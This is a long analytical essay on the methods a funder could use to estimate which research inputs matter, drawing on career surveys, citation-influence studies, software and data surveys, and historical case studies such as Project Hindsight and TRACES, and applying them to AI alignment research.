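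In a survey of research inputs, the equivalent respondent would be an author at an AI company who rates the company's internal tools. Such authors may be the only people who can say how useful those tools are. If a funder also gives their papers extra weight, a few employees can decide how their own employer ranks.

Founders did something similar for student groups. In his analysis of local groups, Rose notes that a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some said that running the group had drawn them further into its ideas. This effect is real, but it depends on being an organiser and may not apply to ordinary members. Similarly, a person who writes a software library probably learns more from it than its users do.

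Rose's figures for particular groups also reflect some of his own judgment. For 8 of the 155 respondents who had dealt with a group, he and his colleagues changed the rating after reading the rest of the answers. In one case they lowered "helped" to "slightly helped" because the group seemed to play little part in the respondent's story. Comparing answers is a sensible check, and they changed few ratings. But these changes assume that the unprompted story is more reliable than the prompted rating, which the survey had left open.

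Open Philanthropy was in the most awkward position, because it ran the survey, knew who had written each answer, and funded or might one day fund many of the respondents and the organisations they were rating. To encourage criticism, it told respondents that even weak negative impressions were useful, and it offered a separate form for anonymous remarks. For all but a few influences, less than 10% of the points came from reports of harm. Most respondents may have experienced little harm, since the organisers had chosen people whose careers were going well. They may also have been polite to a funder, and the answers don't distinguish between these explanations.

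Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, conducted in the same year, offers a rough comparison. It had about ten times as many respondents, from across the effective altruism movement. They most often chose personal contact with other members, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell (which recommends charities) and local groups as the main influences on their ability to do good. The prominence of personal contact, 80,000 Hours and local groups fits Open Philanthropy's unprompted results fairly well. But these respondents were less involved in the movement and had less reason to deal with a large foundation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who ran the survey.

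### The 2023 survey and the argument for more programmes

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published the results for one unprompted question, which asked respondents for the four influences that had mattered most to their current careers. Of 329 respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Respondents most often named university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%), the EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%) and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety (11%). Only 14 people (4%) named Open Philanthropy itself, which had also ranked low in unprompted answers three years earlier.

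Respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, along with people early in their careers. Bergal cautions that the team found them in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that run such programmes, and that they may have had funded programmes in mind because they knew who was asking. The recruitment method could affect the results a lot. If, for example, 100 of the 329 came through these organisations and 90 of those named a funded programme, only 107 (47%) of the other 229 would need to name one for the total to reach 60%. Bergal doesn't publish the real split, but she writes that her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

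Even with a perfect sample, the 60% would depend on how many programmes the funder supports. The more it supports, the more likely one of them is to appear among a respondent's four answers, so the funder could raise the figure by making grants to organisations that were already doing well without it. The figure therefore reflects the importance of the programmes. To learn what its money had achieved, the funder would also need to know which programmes would have closed, shrunk or found another donor without its grants.

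The results are also old for this field, as they mainly capture influences from 2020 to 2022. Only six respondents named MATS, a research fellowship that was new at the time. A funder that strictly followed the 2023 ranking would have cut it, but Bergal lists it among her team's biggest grantees in 2026.

Bergal uses the survey to argue that "capacity-building", meaning work that brings capable people into the field and trains them, is badly underrated. She thinks many of the people larger safety organisations are now hiring for technical and policy work could start such programmes or be among their first employees, and would do more good that way. Her own team of 11 gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so she has a stake in this conclusion, which she does not hide.

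80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field cited a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. The guide says that Coefficient Giving ran the survey, but it leaves out Bergal's cautions about how her team found respondents and why they may have had funded programmes in mind. The number may be right, since some fieldbuilding projects had other funders. 80,000 Hours came second in the survey and receives money from Coefficient Giving.

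Bergal also asked nine people what had mattered most to them. She chose them herself and admits to some cherry-picking, but their answers are still helpful because several address what would have happened otherwise. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, said it definitely would not exist without MATS. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thought she had taken AI safety seriously perhaps six months earlier because she knew people at Oxford who already cared about it. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research thought he probably would not have got his job there without a conversation in a hot tub. A count of top-four influences would include each of these as one mention, regardless of how much difference it made.

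These judgments about one's own past are hard to make. On average, respondents to the 2020 survey first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, and thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them. The organisers took this as some evidence for reaching people at school, but suspected that respondents might be remembering their younger selves as more receptive than they were, or might want to seem as if they had always cared.

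Much of the discussion under Bergal's post was about effects that neither survey could measure. One commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of earlier efforts to get people interested in catastrophic risks from AI. If they count, the commenter said, those efforts have probably done more harm than good. Another replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of concern about the problem. Bergal agreed with much of this reply and doubted that the companies' founding had sped AI up enough to outweigh the benefits. A respondent who credits a student group with their job at an AI company looks like a success in the survey, whether those efforts did more good or harm overall.

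Another worry was that training programmes supply staff for research that makes AI more capable. Supporters cited an analysis of MATS alumni, in which 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% worked on capabilities. A commenter from MATS, using data that followed alumni over time, gave a less favourable ratio of about eight in safety roles for each one in capabilities, but thought that one additional safety researcher might offset as many as 100 capabilities researchers. Someone else objected that some alignment research also speeds up capabilities, in which case job titles alone don't show whether alumni are contributing to that.

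One participant expected that about half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at AI research, and would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. Bergal answered that people often go from first contact to useful work in under a year. Another commenter thought that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research and most of it by helping others understand the situation. If that is right, career surveys may be a poor substitute for a survey of research inputs, because the influences that produce the most valuable careers may be quite different from the inputs that produce the most valuable papers.

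Commenters also discussed opportunity cost. One had met dozens of people with long experience in other worthwhile work, such as public health, who seemed to feel pressure to move into AI whatever their skills. Someone replied that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk. Both surveys would record what drew those doctors to AI risk, but not what their former patients and colleagues lost.

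## Surveys of scientists about the papers, software and data behind their work

Surveys of scientists in other fields have asked about particular results instead of whole careers. In the largest, reported in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022), 9,380 authors rated how much 17,154 of the references in their own papers had influenced them. The researchers wanted to find out how often authors cite a paper because it influenced them. Authors also cite papers to give background, to criticise them or to make an argument look well supported, and citation counts don't distinguish between these reasons.

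### What authors owe to the papers they cite

In early 2018 the team emailed 63,049 authors of papers published in 2015, asking mainly about references in 15 fields, from oncology to linguistics. About 15% completed the survey, compared with 90% for Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, whose respondents were paid. Each author saw two references from one of their own papers, with the abstracts, and answered "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gives the five answer options in full. The last column of the table adds examples from the invented paper about models that agree with users who are wrong.

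| Answer | Explanation that respondents saw | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very minor | "paper would've been very similar without this reference" | A source for the general point that language models make mistakes |
| 2. Minor | "influenced a small part of paper, e.g. added sentence(s) to Discussion" | A rival theory that she mentions near the end |
| 3. Moderate | "influenced an important part of the paper, e.g. additional analysis" | A paper that prompted her to add a control experiment |
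| 4. Major | "influenced a core part of paper, e.g. choice of theory or method" | The paper that introduced her way of deleting activations |
| 5. Very major | "motivated the entire project" | The forum post that gave her the topic, if she cited it |

More than half of the references (53.6%) had minor influence or less, and 17.6% had major or very major influence. These figures exclude references to respondents' own work, because Radicchi and colleagues had found that authors judge their own papers much more favourably than other people's. About half of the references were drawn evenly from across the range of citation counts, so rarely cited papers had more weight than they do in an ordinary reference list. The share with minor influence or less might be somewhat lower in an ordinary list.

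Famous papers did tend to matter more. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared references rated by the same author, so that generous raters could not produce the pattern by themselves. If *p* is the chance that a reference had at least major influence and *c* is its number of citations, their model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+0.343\,\log_{10}c,$$

where *a* stands for everything else in the model. Each tenfold increase in citations multiplies the odds of major influence by about 1.4. The estimated chance is 6.2% for a reference with 1 citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000.

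The curve's slope is more informative than its level. Half of the references in the sample had 21 citations or fewer, where the curve gives about 9%, yet respondents reported major influence for 17.6% of all references. The curve probably describes a typical respondent, and a minority who often report major influence can raise the overall share well above it.

Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that one paper with 1,000 citations is likely to be much more influential than 100 papers with 10 citations each. Their curve suggests a smaller difference. If every citation had the rate of major influence that the curve gives for its paper's final citation count, the single paper would have had major influence about 156 times and the 100 papers about 85 times in total. For papers with up to about 100 citations, the team thinks counts are a reasonable guide to influence. A funder who counts citations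 will therefore undervalue the most famous inputs, but by less than the range from 6.2% to 20.6% might suggest.

The odds that respondents rated a reference as a major influence were about half as high when a co-author had added it as when they had added it themselves. Respondents also knew the contents of co-authors' references less well. Co-authors may add less important references, or respondents may not know how a reference influenced the colleague who added it. Alignment papers often have several authors, and the one who answers a survey may not be the one who wrote the code or chose the dataset.

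Respondents also rated the first reference they saw about 0.28 points lower than the second, after controlling for citations and expertise. That gap is roughly twice the difference associated with a tenfold increase in citations. The order may not have caused it, because the team chose the two references by different rules. A survey of research inputs could avoid this ambiguity by showing the inputs in random order.

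In the earlier version of the study, authors had found about 58% of the references before the project began or in its early stages. They rated references from before the project about one point higher for influence than those they found while drafting the paper. So people can give an early input a lot of credit when a survey lists it. If authors do forget how their projects started, they may miss more of the early inputs when they answer from memory.

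### What changed when authors saw citation counts

Authors may find it more respectable to have learned from a famous paper than from an obscure one. The survey included an experiment that is relevant to this, though it mainly tested whether citation counts affect how good a paper seems. A random 15% of respondents saw each reference's citation count and its rank among papers from the same field and year. The other 85% answered the same questions without this information.

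Respondents rated each reference on a scale from 1 to 99, with 50 for a typical paper. For the less-cited half of references, showing respondents the citation count reduced the average rating by 2.9 points for overall quality, 3.7 for novelty, 3.6 for significance and 4.9 for how widely the results apply. The rating for validity (how sound the work is) fell by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. For the more-cited half, showing the counts made little difference. The team estimates that showing them lowered the overall rating of all but about the top tenth of papers.

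These effects are small, between 0.15 and 0.23 standard deviations. But the respondents had already read or at least cited these papers, and many probably knew roughly how famous each one was. People less familiar with an input might react more strongly. Printing download figures beside each tool in a questionnaire risks lowering the ratings of nearly all the tools.

The supplement to *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* applies the same test to the ratings of influence. The team reasoned that if respondents were giving famous papers too much credit in order to look good, reminding them of the citation count should make them do it more. The reminder changed the average rating by −0.006 points on the five-point scale (standard error 0.056) in the lower half and by about +0.017 in the upper half. The team concludes that this bias is small or absent.

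The result is encouraging for surveys of research inputs. An effect as large as the one on quality would have moved the influence ratings by at least 0.16 points, which is outside the 95% confidence interval for the lower half (about −0.12 to 0.10). Answers to the influence question may be harder to sway than ratings of a paper's quality because the question describes concrete consequences, such as an added sentence or a choice of method.

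Still, the test can only detect bias that a reminder makes worse. Respondents who already knew that a paper was famous might have given it too much credit whether or not they saw the number, and the two groups would then look the same. The test also gives only an imprecise estimate of how much the counts widened the gap between famous and obscure papers. Without the counts, references in the upper half scored only 0.097 points higher for influence than those in the lower half. The confidence interval for the widening runs from about −0.11 to 0.15, so it includes an effect larger than the gap itself. The experiment also doesn't show whether people know what influenced them, and Teplitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that people's reports about their own mental processes may be unreliable.

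### Asking for a short list of essential references

For *Measuring academic influence* (2015), Zhu, Turney and colleagues asked researchers to pick out the most important references in their own papers instead of rating each one. They needed the labels to train a program to recognise influential citations. Forty researchers, 30 of them computer scientists, responded to a blog post and labelled the references in 100 papers. They marked 322 of the 3,143 references as essential, about 10%, or 3.2 per paper.

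The form may have suggested that number, since it opened with the statement that most papers rest on "1, 2, 3 or 4 essential references". The papers averaged about 31 references, and at the rate in the Teplitskiy survey, five or six of those would have had major influence. The difference in fields may explain some of the gap, but a funder who wants to know how many inputs a typical paper depends on shouldn't put a number in the question.

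The form also described essential references in two ways, as ones that inspired the core of the work and as ones without which the work would have been impossible. The forum post in the invented paper fits the first description, and the paper that introduced the dataset fits the second. Because the form added that other references "merely support the work", some authors may have left out papers about tools. Zhu and colleagues thought that authors would be less likely to mark papers about methods.

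Zhu and colleagues defined an influential reference as one the citing authors call influential, but they accepted that these authors can be wrong. Authors may feel obliged to name a paper because it is popular, respected or well written. They may also leave out a paper that influenced them without their noticing, or one whose influence they would rather not admit because they are jealous of a rival. Zhu and colleagues still knew of no more reliable method than asking the authors.

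There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Obligation leads respondents to give well-known papers too much credit, jealousy leads them to give competitors too little, and they probably most often overlook the influence of ideas they absorbed long ago. A larger sample would make the averages more precise but would not correct these errors.

The text of a paper offers a partial check on its authors' survey answers. Zhu and colleagues found that the number of times a paper mentions a reference was one of the best predictors of whether its authors called the reference essential. If an author gives a dataset most of the credit but mentions it only once in the paper, a funder might ask a follow-up question. The author could still be right, because a software library she used every day may need only one sentence in the methods section.

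Few references appear essential even when people other than a paper's authors judge them. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Teufel and others, who classified references by reading the papers and found that 18.9% supplied something essential, such as a definition, a tool or a starting point. This is close to the 17.6% that authors rated as major in the Teplitskiy survey, but the definitions and fields differ enough that the agreement may be a coincidence.

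### Software and data that people say they could not do without

A funder might also support inputs other than papers. Several surveys have asked about software and data directly, usually by having researchers imagine working without them.

The best-known of these surveys is the *UK Research Software Survey 2014* (Hettrick, Antonioletti and colleagues, 2014), which invited 1,000 randomly selected researchers at each of 15 research-intensive universities. It defined research software as anything that generates, processes or analyses results for publication, from a few lines of one's own code to a professional package, but excluded word processors and web searches. 417 people answered, or about 3%. Although the invitations were random, the respondents may not be representative, since people who care about software have more reason to answer a survey about it.

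Hettrick (2014), in *It's impossible to conduct research without software*, reports that 92% of respondents used research software and that about 70% said their work would not be practical without it. Respondents named 566 different packages, and the most popular were Matlab (used by 20% of respondents), R (16%), SPSS (15%) and Excel (12%). So although a large majority depended on software, no single package could have been essential to more than a fifth of respondents.

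Nangia and Katz (2017), in *Surveying the U.S. National Postdoctoral Association Regarding Software Use and Training*, adapted the British questions for postdoctoral researchers, who have a doctorate but usually not yet a permanent post. They emailed 6,281 people and received 209 answers. Respondents could say that they would manage without research software but with more effort, which separates inconvenience from dependence. Nangia and Katz were puzzled that about 5% of the men said they used no research software, but only 2% said that losing it would make no difference to them. The sample had about 88 men, so the gap is only two or three people and may mean very little.

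A later study, *Software and skills for research computing in the UK* (Barker, Breitmoser and colleagues, 2023), surveyed about 400 people who use or support research computing. Barker and colleagues asked respondents to name up to three pieces of software they had used in the last month, and explained that they were interested in the most important ones. The most common answers were Python, MATLAB and R. The researchers concluded that people had mostly named programming languages and that the question had not worked. An alignment researcher might similarly write "Python" and leave out the Python library for editing activations, which did the specialised part of the work. A follow-up question about particular packages would probably have helped.

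Of the same respondents, 87% said they had discovered software through colleagues, the most common route, and 75% through a paper, talk or event. Some of the credit for a tool may therefore belong to the person who recommended it.

The largest surveys about data come from EMBL-EBI, a European institute that maintains free public databases for biologists. In the newest, reported in May 2026, 71% of more than 2,500 respondents said they could not do their work, or would need much more time and effort, without access to the databases. EMBL-EBI (2026) also estimates that about 520,000 people used the databases directly in 2025.

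EMBL-EBI's previous evaluation, *EMBL-EBI impact report 2021* by the consultants Beagrie and Houghton (2021), drew on a larger survey, with 4,920 usable responses (EMBL-EBI, 2021). EMBL, the institute's parent organisation, reports that 58% of respondents said of the last dataset they used that they could neither have collected it themselves nor obtained it elsewhere.

| Survey | Respondents | What they considered | Result |
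|---|---|---|---|
| Hettrick, 2014 | 417 UK researchers | Whether their work would be practical without software | About 70% said it would not |
| Nangia and Katz, 2017 | 209 US postdoctoral researchers | Losing research software | Not practical to work: 63%; possible with more effort: 31%; no significant difference: 6% |
| Barker and colleagues, 2021–22 | About 400 users and supporters of research computing in the UK | "How important is software to your research" | Essential: 85%; very important: 8%; important: 4% |
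| Beagrie and Houghton, 2021 | 4,920 users of EMBL-EBI data | Whether they could have collected or found their last dataset elsewhere | Neither: 58% |
| EMBL-EBI, 2026 | More than 2,500 users | Losing access to EMBL-EBI data | Impossible, or much more time and effort: 71% |

The question about the last dataset is the most useful of these for a funder because it concerns one real, recent piece of work and asks about replacement. Specifying the last dataset also keeps respondents from picking their most impressive example. However, that dataset may have played a trivial part in their research, and an irreplaceable dataset would count once whether it supported a footnote or a discovery.

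The organisers of these surveys had a stake in the answers. Hettrick works for the Software Sustainability Institute, which helps researchers with software. While the British survey was still running, Hettrick (2014) wrote in *Researchers both rely on software* that almost every significant advance of the past 30 years would have been impossible without software. EMBL-EBI (2024) told people at the start of that year's user survey that they could "help us make the case" for maintaining its databases. The databases are free, so their users have good reason to help. Beagrie and Houghton's evaluation was part of a programme led by EMBL-EBI, though they describe it as independent.

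People have also stated the results more strongly when repeating them. Respondents in Britain said that working without software would not be practical, but Hettrick used the word "impossible" in the headline. Nangia and Katz write in their summary that 63% "could not do their research" without it, although these respondents, too, had said only that it would not be practical. *A survey of the state of the practice for research software* (Carver, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 60% would be unable to continue working if their software stopped functioning. Barker and colleagues write that 70% of research relies on software, but the 70% is a share of people. In their executive summary, they also write that 97% see software "as important as their own research", which looks like a slip, since the main text has "important to".

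### Why "essential" cannot rank inputs

We can't use these percentages to rank software and databases, because the surveys were worded differently and sampled different groups. The 71% for databases includes people who could carry on with much more time and effort. The 63% for software counts only the American postdoctoral researchers who depended on it by the strictest answer. Adding the 31% who could manage with more effort raises the software figure to 94%, which puts it above the databases instead of below. EMBL-EBI surveyed people who already used its databases, whereas Nangia and Katz surveyed postdoctoral researchers whether or not they used software.

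One person can truthfully call many inputs essential, so identical wording would not solve the problem. EMBL-EBI published a comment from a structural biologist in Belgium whose work relies on four different databases. Losing any one of them might stop a project, but that is no reason to rate one above another. EMBL's laboratory services were rated even more highly than its databases, with 91% of users calling them vital to their research, according to EMBL's *Making a difference*.

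Suppose a funder asks 100 alignment researchers whether they could have done their last project without each of three inputs: an open-weight model, a software library and a dataset. If 96, 95 and 93 of them say no, the funder learns that all three kinds of input are commonly needed. Each figure has a margin of error of about four or five percentage points, so a survey of another 100 researchers could easily produce a different order. Surveying thousands would settle the order, but the ranking would still reflect only how many researchers need each input, not how much they would lose without it.

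The same yes-or-no answer can also cover very different amounts of effort. The researcher in the invented paper might say that replacing either her model or her library would take significant extra effort, although one would take two days and the other three weeks. Asking for the number of days would preserve the difference, though the answers would involve some guesswork.

Funders rarely have to decide whether a whole category of input should exist. Knowing how much researchers would lose without any research software does little to help a funder value another year's maintenance for one package. A researcher could call software essential and still not care whether she has the current version of her favourite library or the next one. To help the funder decide, she would have to say what she would do if the library stopped working with new models. She might repair it herself, switch to a competitor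 or study older models.

The cost of replacing software can also be estimated. Carver and colleagues cite estimates by developers of AstroPy, a software package for astronomers, that rewriting it would cost about $8.5 million and that its yearly economic impact on astronomy is about $1.5 million. The developers have a stake in the package, but their estimates at least suggest that it would be much harder to replace than a script someone could rewrite in an afternoon. Rewriting cost is still a poor measure of value when a free alternative exists, or when much of the code does things nobody needs.

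### How much carries over to alignment research

Alignment is too small a field for a copy of the Teplitskiy survey. If each of the roughly 125 researchers in the survey by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop rated two randomly chosen references, there would be 250 ratings. At the rate found in other sciences, about 44 of them would report major or very major influence. Those 44 would be spread over so many papers, posts and tools that most would get one such rating or none.

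The funder could learn more from the same people by asking them all about the same 20 widely used inputs. With 125 ratings per input, and answers as varied as in the Teplitskiy survey, two inputs' average ratings would need to differ by roughly a quarter of a point for the difference to clearly exceed chance. This would be enough to distinguish a tool that shaped many projects from one that people cite out of politeness, but not two tools with similar ratings. The survey would also need space for people to add other inputs.

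References are also harder to find for alignment research. Teplitskiy and colleagues drew their sample from Web of Science, a database that records citations between papers in academic journals. Much alignment research appears as forum posts, which may have links instead of a reference list and may link to a post only to define a term. An organiser could collect the links from a post and ask its author about each one, much as Teplitskiy and colleagues did with references.

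It is also unclear whether famous work has the same advantage in alignment. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly chose fields in which citation measures are prominent, and they warn that their findings may not hold elsewhere. Forum posts often display a score based on readers' votes, which could have a similar effect to citation measures. If a low score discourages careful reading, a good post may have little influence. A low survey rating would then accurately reflect the post's influence, but not what it could have contributed with more readers.

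## Studies that trace finished innovations back to their sources

A survey of authors usually covers only the inputs they used directly and misses the earlier work those inputs depended on. For example, the invented paper about models that agree with users who are wrong relied on a library for editing a model's activations. Someone had to work out how to edit activations before anyone could write that library, and the researcher may never have heard of that person.

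In a case history, experts pick a finished innovation, such as a missile or a drug, and ask the people who built it where each important idea came from. They then ask the same question of the sources those people name, check documents along the way, and produce a dated list of events. In the 1960s, two American government agencies used this method and reached opposite conclusions about basic research, which aims to understand something rather than to solve a practical problem.

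### Weapons and video recorders

The Defense Department's study, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covered 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, from nuclear missiles to a night-vision scope. Teams of the department's own scientists and engineers compared each system with its predecessor and looked for science or technology that the older one lacked. For each advance they found, they asked the current user where it came from, interviewed that source, and continued until they reached the originator. Hundreds of people searched their files and memories for the teams.

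In this study, an event was a new idea together with the first work showing that it was feasible. The teams documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of those they could have found with more time. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only part of that 9% came from undirected research, in which scientists pursue their own questions instead of a problem someone has set them.

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) was a response to Hindsight's preliminary findings. It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them). The researchers sorted events into "nonmission" research, done without special regard for its use,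 mission-oriented research, and development. About 70% of the events were nonmission, and the foundation concluded that all five innovations originated in such research.

### Why the answers differed

Hindsight's teams generally looked no further back than 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. The TRACES researchers went back to the 1850s. Their history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. If it had gone back only 20 years from that use, it would have begun in the 1930s.

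The TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much a 20-year limit matters. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of the nonmission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. About 70 of every 100 events were nonmission, so the limit would remove 49 of those and leave 21. If development work came at least as late as mission-oriented research, between 19 and 30 of the other 30 events would remain. The nonmission share would then fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%. That is a large drop, but the remaining share is still several times what Hindsight's teams credited to all science.

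Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed Hindsight and wrote its final report, knew about this problem. Directed basic research had taken about nine years to reach a weapons system, but some undirected research had taken 20 or more. He therefore warned that the study was not a valid basis for judging the long-term value of undirected research.

The teams also compared each weapon with its predecessor, which left out whatever both had relied on, including Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. Open Philanthropy's survey similarly left out common influences by telling people to ignore those they shared with their classmates. Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight* (1967) attributes most of the improvement in weapons to the combined effect of many innovations, only 10% of which existed when the older system was designed. That figure is low partly because of the comparison, since the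 older system's designers would already have used much of what was available to them.

The TRACES researchers chose new kinds of product instead of better versions of old ones. Two of their five cases, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are mainly tools for scientists, so scientists had unsurprisingly done much of the early work. The TRACES researchers also stopped counting events once the innovation existed, whereas Hindsight's teams kept counting while engineers developed the weapon. For the Minuteman II missile, about 60% of the events came after development had started.

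The definition of an event also affected the results. An engineer who learned physics at university can't easily name the experiment behind an equation and is more likely to name the colleague who suggested using it. Isenson thought undirected research reached engineers largely through education and handbooks, neither of which counted as an event. The TRACES researchers had less detailed rules for classifying events, and the team for each innovation applied them independently. A team could have classed work on a new material as nonmission research where Hindsight's teams would have called it technology.

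Hindsight's teams also gave every event the same weight. Isenson argued that a transistor would have been of little use in a missile's computer without small capacitors and a suitable power supply, so these indispensable inputs deserved equal credit. But the transistor was useful in far more systems than most of the other advances, and Isenson conceded that equal weights made sense only within a single weapons system.

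With these rules fixed, the results were fairly repeatable. Two teams separately studied the same torpedo, and one examined almost 40% more events than the other. The longer list included about 90% of the events on the shorter one, and the breakdowns by cost and source of funding were much the same. This suggests that individual investigators' judgment was not the main reason for the gap between Hindsight and TRACES, though it doesn't show that Hindsight's rules were right.

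### What the sponsors wanted to know

Hindsight was partly meant to find out whether the Defense Department could cut its research budget and rely on work paid for by NASA and the National Science Foundation. The teams found that the department had directly funded 85% of the events and that defence contractors had funded another 9%. The department used this finding in the preface to the final report to justify asking for more research money. It had less reason to welcome a finding that science had contributed little, because it also funded basic research, and it reaffirmed its commitment to doing so in the preface.

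The National Science Foundation had good reason to want a reply to Hindsight, because its main purpose was to support basic research and, according to the National Academies, Congress and the armed services had reacted quickly to Hindsight's preliminary findings. The foundation and the Defense Department, which sponsored Hindsight, could each get a favorable answer without falsifying anything, by studying the kind of innovation it cared about over the period when its own spending was most likely to show up.

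The people who supplied the evidence had interests too. The team studying Minuteman II reported that companies willingly sent in accounts of their contributions because they hoped to profit. Government laboratories had less to gain, and had often lost the staff and records needed to document their own contributions. Someone tracing an alignment result might likewise get a prompt reply from the company that maintains a tool and none from a theorist who left the field years ago.

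### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps worried that politicians were applying Hindsight's conclusions to medicine. In 1966 President Johnson had said that after so much basic research it was time to "zero in on the targets". Comroe and Dripps (1976) asked about 40 physicians to list the most important advances in heart and lung medicine and had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on them. The top ten included heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. Comroe and Dripps identified 137 bodies of knowledge that had to exist before these ten advances could be made, and then 529 key articles.

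In 41% of these articles, the authors showed no interest in treating or explaining a disease. Comroe and Dripps classed 62% of the work as basic research, which they defined as any attempt to find the mechanism behind an effect, even with a disease in mind. A definition that excluded research done with a disease in mind would lower the share by 25 percentage points, to 37%.

The choice of which advances to trace matters about as much. Articles with no clinical aim made up 56% of the key articles for new diagnostic methods but only 16% for the prevention of polio. A panel that chose more vaccines and fewer diagnostic methods would have made basic research look less important, even with the same tracing method.

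Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They completed the first stage and improved on it by having hundreds of doctors, nurses and managers vote on the leading advances. But they could not tell how Comroe and Dripps had chosen their physicians, how many had refused to take part, or how 529 articles had been picked out of thousands. Outside reviewers had selected an average of 8.4 key articles per topic, compared with Comroe and Dripps's 6.7, but the published account doesn't show how often they had picked the same ones.

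The worst problem was deciding what counts as essential knowledge, and more detailed records would not have solved it. Grant and colleagues found that a strict reading of the definition gave every advance much the same history, from a basic discovery through animal experiments to trials on people, while a loose reading also brought in engineering and statistics, with no obvious place to stop. They concluded that the original study, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

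They then tried using citations. For each of five advances, they collected papers from 1995 to 1999, took the 5% of references that those papers cited most often, and repeated the step twice to get four generations of papers. They used a standard journal classification to identify papers published in basic research journals. In the oldest generation, the share of papers from these journals ranged from 2% for ultrasound to 23% for steroids given before birth, although their summary gives the upper figure as 21%.

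Grant and colleagues contrast these figures with the 62% that Comroe and Dripps found, but the two methods measure different things. Grant and colleagues count a discovery about mechanisms as clinical if it appeared in a clinical journal. For four of the five advances, half of the papers in the oldest generation date from about 1980 or later, which is late for the origins of a treatment used in the 1990s. More than a third of all the papers were in unclassified journals, which lowers every percentage.

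The change between generations is more informative, because the same method was used for each generation. The table gives the share of basic research in the newest and oldest generations, first for all papers and then for only those in classified journals.

| Advance | Newest, all papers | Oldest, all papers | Newest, classified only | Oldest, classified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement surfactant (keeps babies' lungs open) | 8% | 21% | 10% | 39% |
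| Steroids before birth | 11% | 23% | 14% | 37% |
| Mechanical ventilation | 10% | 18% | 14% | 28% |
| Intravenous feeding | 2% | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| Ultrasound | 3% | 2% | 5% | 3% |

For three of the advances, going back roughly 13 to 17 years greatly increased the share of basic research. The figures for intravenous feeding rest on one or two basic papers, and those for ultrasound show no increase. Looking further back therefore often, but not always, raises the share of basic research.

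The history of the steroid treatment shows why. In 1969 Liggins reported an experiment in which a hormone triggered early labour in sheep. The treated premature lambs had well-aerated lungs, while many of the untreated ones died. A trial in women followed in 1972, but the treatment became standard only after researchers had combined the results of many trials in the 1990s. Doctors asked in 1999 what had recently changed their practice could truthfully have named a statistical summary of those trials without mentioning the sheep experiment.

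### The same cut-off applied to an alignment paper

Alignment theory is in much the same position as the sheep experiment. Suppose the researcher published her paper in 2026, and someone traced it back through the seven steps below. All the dates are invented.

| Year | Step | Kind | What it led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Open-weight model | Tool or data | The paper |
| 2025 | Software library | Tool or data | The paper |
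| 2025 | Dataset of questions | Tool or data | The paper |
| 2022 | Experiment that changed a model's behaviour by editing activations | Experiment | The library |
| 2019 | Forum post predicting that models trained on approval would try to please | Theory | The paper's topic and the dataset |
| 2015 | Mathematical paper on systems that exploit mistakes in their goals | Theory | The forum post |
| 2012 | Theory of how neural networks represent concepts | Theory | The experiment |

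With every step counted equally, the cut-off date changes how credit for the same paper is divided. A cut-off at the start of 2025 leaves three steps, and tools and data get 100% of the credit. A cut-off at the start of 2010 includes all seven steps, so tools and data get 3/7 (43%), theory gets 43%, and the experiment gets the remaining 14%.

A survey question about the past year has a similar effect, but the effect depends on when the researcher used an input rather than when someone created it. She ran the library every week but read the forum post at the start of an eighteen-month project, so she could leave the post out even if she remembered it and knew when she had read it.

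The longer period isn't necessarily correct, though, because the person tracing the chain followed the ideas back to 2012 but didn't trace the library back to earlier software. Adding a machine-learning package from 2016 and a numerical package from 2011 would bring the chain to nine steps, with 56% of the credit going to tools and data and 33% to theory. A theorist and a programmer could both trace the same paper honestly and still follow different branches.

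A finished innovation also tends to depend less on work further back in the chain. Suppose that without the 2012 theory there was a 50% chance that nobody would have done the 2022 experiment, and that without the experiment there was a 50% chance that nobody would have written the library. If the theory mattered to the library only through the experiment, removing the theory would have had a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of preventing the library. Counting each step as one event hides this and gives old theory more credit the more steps someone finds.

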